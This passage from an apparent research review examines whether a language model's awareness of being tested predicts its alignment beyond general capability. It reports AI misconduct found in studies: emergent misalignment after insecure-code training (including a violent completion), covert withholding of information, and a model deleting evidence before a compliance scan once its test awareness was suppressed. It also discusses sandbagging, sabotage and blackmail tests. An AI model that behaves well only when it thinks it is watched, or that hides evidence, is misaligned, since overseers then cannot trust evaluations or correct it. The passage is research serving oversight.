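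Differences between the studies could explain why Petrova and Burden found a single factor and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three. Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviours, which makes smaller factors hard to detect. They also used one judge throughout, which can make separate behaviours look alike, whereas the other study used different scoring methods for most benchmarks, including text matching and trained classifiers.

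Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not control for general capability or compare their factors with it, so some of the factors could partly reflect capability. Truthfulness is the most likely candidate, because TruthfulQA helps to define it and correlated strongly with capability in *Safetywashing*. If truthfulness is mostly capability, refusal strictness must be nearly independent of capability, since the two factors correlate at 0.01. That would fit the weak correlations between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. The comparison between the studies is imperfect because *Safetywashing* used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored written answers by their similarity to reference answers. That scoring was unstable. When they queried the same model again, the verdict changed on a median of 25 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.8 per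 cent for a benchmark scored by a classifier.

### Model size and emergent misalignment

The studies so far measure how models behave as released. A developer might also want to know how easily further training could make a model misaligned. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to express a wish to harm people or take over the world when answering questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

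Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether a model's size predicts how misaligned it becomes after training on insecure code. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They also trained a second copy of each on secure code, to separate the effect of the code being insecure from the general effects of further training. Both copies completed 240 sentences, and a judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. When completing "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun before shooting them.

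Across 13 models, the gap between the two copies correlated with model size at 0.67 (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.19 to 0.89), so size explained 45 per cent of the variance. The largest models account for most of this correlation. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the published gaps correlate with size at only about 0.3, which is compatible with no relationship in such a small sample. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned in both training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that there may be a threshold above 200 billion parameters.

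Models of equal size also differed. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version both have 671 billion parameters, but the average gap was 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 points for the base version. Size is only a rough guide to general capability, so a proper capability score might explain some of the difference. The additional training that turned the base version into a chatbot might also explain some of it.

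How well size predicts the outcome also depends on the training. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, the correlation rose to 0.90 and size explained 81 per cent of the variance, which would leave a precursor little to add. But lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) can remove most of the effect in a large model. At 3 per cent of the default rate, GPT-4o's gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model still learned almost all of the coding task.

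Schreiber and Goldstein also tried a predictor besides size, the model's alignment score before training, though this isn't a precursor skill. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment during training on insecure code, with a partial correlation of −0.60 after controlling for size. The starting score therefore appeared to add information beyond size, but it had almost no relationship with the gap between the insecure and secure copies (a correlation of −0.15), which suggests that well-aligned models lose more in any further training. Noise would also produce some of the pattern, because a model whose starting score is too high by chance will probably score lower later even if nothing has changed.

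### Predicting from both scores at once

A direct test would use a precursor score and a general capability score together to predict an alignment property. No published study seems to have done this, though two come close. The literature is recent and scattered, so such a study would be easy to miss.

Nayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between detecting tests and resisting changes in how a harmful request is framed. Controlling for the logarithm of model size barely changed it, to −0.77, which means test detection accounts for about 59 per cent of the variance in resistance that size leaves unexplained. The correlation was −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone, so the mixture of base and tuned models does not explain it. With 37 models, the result is also too strong to dismiss as chance, even though it was one of 15 correlations.

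Model size is a poor substitute for general capability, so capability could still explain the correlation even after controlling for size. But to produce a correlation of −0.79 by itself, capability would have to correlate at 0.79 or more, in absolute value, with both test detection and resistance to framing. That would be surprising for test detection, which hardly improved when the same models reasoned before answering. Resistance to framing is also an uncertain measure of alignment, because a model that complied with a harmful request however it was worded would be just as consistent as one that always refused.

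*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) has a better control but a less suitable outcome. It examines how language models decide whether to act, and separates a model's sensitivity (how well it distinguishes situations that warrant action from those that don't) from its criterion (how ready it is to act in general). An assistant that acts too readily and one that is too cautious could have the same sensitivity. The study measured the sensitivity of 18 models on its own test and compared it with their sensitivity on four outside benchmarks.

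| Control | Models | Correlation on three of the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Model size | 18 | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| None | 15 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| MMLU | 15 | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The specific score did not correlate positively with the outcome on the fourth benchmark, even without a control. On the other three, it kept most of its predictive value after the study controlled for size, and somewhat less after the study controlled for MMLU. This illustrates why size is too lenient a control. The results with the MMLU control are borderline statistically significant, and MMLU is only one benchmark, so a broader capability score might reduce the correlations further. The outcome is also an ability, whether a model can tell when to act, while readiness to act would be closer to an alignment property.

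Petrova and Burden's data would be a practical starting point for a direct test, because 19 of their models already have both an alignment score and a general capability score. Researchers would only have to measure the same models' situational awareness. The benchmark does score evaluation awareness, but as a behaviour rather than a skill, and the average of 4.83 out of 5 leaves little variation. With 19 models and one control, a partial correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. The awareness score would have to explain more than a fifth of the variance in alignment scores that capability leaves unexplained, or about 11 percentage points of the total variance.

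## Changing awareness while capability stays fixed

Even if someone measured situational awareness in all of Petrova and Burden's models, the models would also differ in developer, training data and age. An experiment on a single model avoids this problem. The experimenter changes only whether the model takes itself to be in a test, then compares its behaviour before and after. If general capability was the same both times, it can't explain a difference in behaviour.

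In the notation used earlier, an alignment property is A = aG + bU + remainder, where G is general capability and U is the specific part of the precursor skill. Across models, precursor scores rise with G, so an analyst needs a very accurate measure of G to estimate b. In an experiment that changes U but not G,

change in A = b × change in U

The experimenter only has to confirm that G stayed the same, which is easier than measuring it accurately. A benchmark that overstates a model's ability will probably overstate it by about the same amount before and after the intervention, so the error cancels out.

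U is a lasting skill, but most published experiments change only whether a model treats a particular conversation as a test.

### Editing a model's reasoning

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) from Apollo Research and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning before it answered, inserting or removing passages in which it reasoned that it was being evaluated. They then counted covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. Adding the passages reduced covert actions, and removing them increased covert actions. Because its parameters did not change, the design kept the model's underlying capability fixed without a before-and-after measurement.

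An inserted passage about someone checking the model's honesty may affect its behavior by emphasizing honesty, as well as by indicating that it is in a test. Inserting a passage of the same length about honesty, with no mention of a test, would help separate the two effects.

Other teams found smaller or less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Knecht and others (2026) in which adding or removing such passages had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. It also cites Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who altered test awareness inside several models and found that the size and direction of the change in safety-relevant behaviour varied between models. If b is positive in some models and negative in others, a single line fitted across all of them could be nearly flat even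 though awareness matters in each.

The Apollo and OpenAI team also followed a training run focused on capabilities, during which evaluation awareness rose from about 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The run doesn't meet the conditions of the experiment described above, because it was meant to raise general capability. Researchers would need general capability scores from the same points in the run to learn whether awareness rose faster than expected from the change in capability. The result does show that a developer can raise evaluation awareness without intending to.

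The rise may not be typical. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied Olmo 3, whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training. The stage that teaches the models to reason raised the share of answers showing any sign of test awareness from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model, and from 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter one. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. Heidari and colleagues did not adjust for general capability.

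### Suppressing the internal representation of a test

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and editing its written reasoning won't remove that awareness. Anthropic has therefore intervened on activations and described the results in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Its researchers find a direction in the activations that separates tests from ordinary conversations, much as Chaudhary and colleagues did, and push the activations away from the testing end while the model takes an alignment test. They have also used features, which are directions that an algorithm finds in the activations and researchers label by the text that triggers them.

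Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports results on 100 invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Without intervention, the model said in more than 80 per cent of them that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing each of the directions the researchers chose made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero for some directions, rose to between 1 and 5 per cent for many, and reached 8 or 9 per cent at most. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions.

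Only the strongest of these effects is clearly larger than chance would produce. If suppression made no difference, each misaligned action would be equally likely to occur with or without it. The probability that eight such actions would all occur in the same condition is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8 per cent. For five actions it is 6 per cent. Trying many directions also raises the chance that one will produce a large effect by luck, although the zeros from the random features are evidence against that explanation.

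In one scenario, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is coming, and during a maintenance window the model could delete the evidence without a record. The model normally refused. When its test awareness was suppressed, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, so awareness may have affected its behaviour without appearing in the text.

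Anthropic offers two explanations for the deletion. The model may have taken every action open to it without considering the ethics, or the intervention may have weakened its reasoning, which would be a change in capability. Another transcript makes a simple loss of understanding less likely, because the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the company's policy.

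Anthropic repeated the experiment on two later models and added a capability check.

| Model | Misaligned behaviour after suppression | Effect of random directions | Capability check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | From 0 to at most 8–9% on the 100 scenarios | None | Removed garbled transcripts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Modest rise in simulated audits | Similar but weaker | Two biology tasks, no significant change |
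| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Moderate rise in simulated audits, from one direction out of four | Much smaller | The same two tasks, no significant change |

The audits are long conversations in which another model tries to draw out bad behaviour. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic concluded that part of the rise came from the disturbance itself, because random features had a similar effect. Suppressing some of the directions made the model more aligned on tests of sycophancy and of helping to deceive users.

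For Opus 4.6, the rise was mostly in cooperation with harmful requests and instructions. Anthropic points out that, in real conversations as well as tests, the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. If so, the intervention may have made the model less suspicious in general, and its effect would not show that the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching.

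Three tests also checked whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or use blackmail. Misaligned actions stayed near zero in all three, even where suppression sharply reduced mentions of testing. This would be stronger evidence that awareness didn't matter if suppression had removed the awareness. Anthropic checked the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its descriptions indicated test awareness in a fairly large share of the transcripts even after suppression.

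### Teaching a model about evaluation

Researchers can also change what a model knows by training it further. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents about a fictional line of models that add a particular symbol to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. The trained model then did the same. A second round of training made it mention tests less often in its reasoning, so the symbol became the main outward sign of awareness.

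Donnelly and colleagues compared how often the symbol appeared under two sets of instructions. The first only identified the model as a member of the fictional line, while the second also included a statement that the conversation was an evaluation.

| Prompts | Symbol without the statement | Symbol with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
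| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agentic Misalignment (temptations for an AI agent) | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Both columns use the same parameters, so the underlying capability is the same. Donnelly and colleagues also checked for damage from the training itself and found no sign of substantial degradation. The statement had a very large effect on harmful requests but almost none on the agent scenarios, so an intervention that works on one test may fail on another. Without a symbol like this one, researchers might conclude that awareness has no effect on behaviour when they had not changed awareness.

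Donnelly and colleagues also used the symbol to check methods for detecting unspoken awareness. They tried to predict from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear. The best reading from an activation oracle had a median AUROC of only 0.63 across four sets of prompts, and the best of the ten probes reached 0.66. These results come from a different model and oracle, but they are a reason for caution about the awareness that Anthropic's oracle seemed to find in Opus 4.6.

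This experiment measured awareness, not an alignment property. Donnelly and colleagues cite two other studies that connect this kind of training to behaviour. Hua and others (2026) trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) only during evaluations, then weakened this behaviour by steering the model's activations towards real use. Because the researchers had built in the link between awareness and behaviour, they knew what effect successfully suppressing awareness should have. However, the behaviour was harmless and its link to awareness was artificial.

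Deckenbach and others (2026) found that models trained on knowledge of how evaluations are designed may act more safely in tests, even when they don't mention the tests. This training comes closest to raising the precursor skill itself, because the model keeps the knowledge across conversations. But the training changes the model's parameters, so the result supports a separate role for awareness only if general capability stayed the same. The models might also have scored as safer because they refused more requests of every kind.

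### Checking that capability did not change

Of these methods, steering and further training most need a capability check. Removing garbled transcripts, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, deals only with the most obvious damage. It can also distort the result. If suppression garbled 20 of 100 transcripts and the model misbehaved in 8 of the other 80, removing the garbled ones would raise the reported rate from 8 to 10 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers need more systematic ways to assess degradation.

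The biology tasks used for the two Opus models are better, but narrow. Anthropic included them to see whether the models were deliberately underperforming. They are multiple-choice questions, which a model might still answer well after losing some of the ability to plan over many steps that the audits and agent tests require. Whether a change is statistically significant also depends on the number of questions. On 100 questions with scores near 50 per cent, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 7 points, so a real 10-point loss could easily go undetected.

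O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran a broader check in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a paper on how to stop bad habits learned in training from spreading. At the end of their reinforcement-learning runs, they ran a battery of capability evaluations on the models from each intervention and on the baselines, each evaluation with and without the prompt that formed part of the intervention. A study of awareness could do the same with the suppression switched on and off.

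Capability scores alone wouldn't reveal a general change in willingness to comply. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a protocol for fine-tuned models that measures capability, refusal and coherence, and includes matched controls trained on harmless data. In the Opus 4.6 audits, measuring refusals of harmless requests before and after suppression would help show whether the model had become worse at recognising misuse or just more compliant.

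### From one model to a comparison of many

A real effect within one model may be of little use for predicting differences between models. Blindfolding drivers would make them crash, but this wouldn't show that eye-test results predict crashes among licensed drivers, who can all see reasonably well. How much a precursor score adds to a prediction depends on the size of b and on how much the skill varies among equally capable models, and an experiment on one model estimates only b.

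Suppose that misaligned actions rise by 8 percentage points when a model's awareness is reduced from 80 per cent of prompts to none. If the same relationship holds between models, two equally capable models whose awareness differs by 20 points should differ by 2 points in misaligned actions. With misaligned actions at around 5 per cent and 100 prompts per model, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. Researchers would need roughly 1,900 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

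Even within one model, a direction that changes behaviour can be a poor predictor of it. Heidari and colleagues steered four open models towards the testing end of a direction, which raised their scores for stated awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But without steering, a prompt's position along that direction hardly predicted whether the answer would mention a test, with an absolute correlation below 0.19 at every layer of all six models they examined. Anthropic found something similar with 1,000 answers from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among answers that didn't mention a test, test-awareness features predicted misaligned actions better than chance, but only weakly.

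Anthropic's comparisons with the older Claude Sonnet 4 roughly indicate how much awareness might contribute to a difference between models. On the 100 scenarios, Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions about 11 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 never did, but suppressing awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to as much as 8 or 9 per cent. Awareness could therefore account for most of that gap, if the strongest direction affected nothing else. On a test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40 per cent, and suppressing awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's rate only from zero to a few per cent, so most of that improvement probably came from something other than awareness.

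The prediction also depends on which kind of awareness the researchers measure. Donnelly and colleagues report UK AI Security Institute figures for two successive Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. If awareness improves behaviour in tests, the first measure predicts a larger improvement for Opus 4.6 than for Opus 4.5, and the second predicts a smaller one.

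Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by repeating the same suppression experiment on twenty or thirty models and checking whether behaviour changes more in models with high residual awareness scores. If it does, the score would help predict how much a model's good results depend on recognising the test, which a general capability score might not show.
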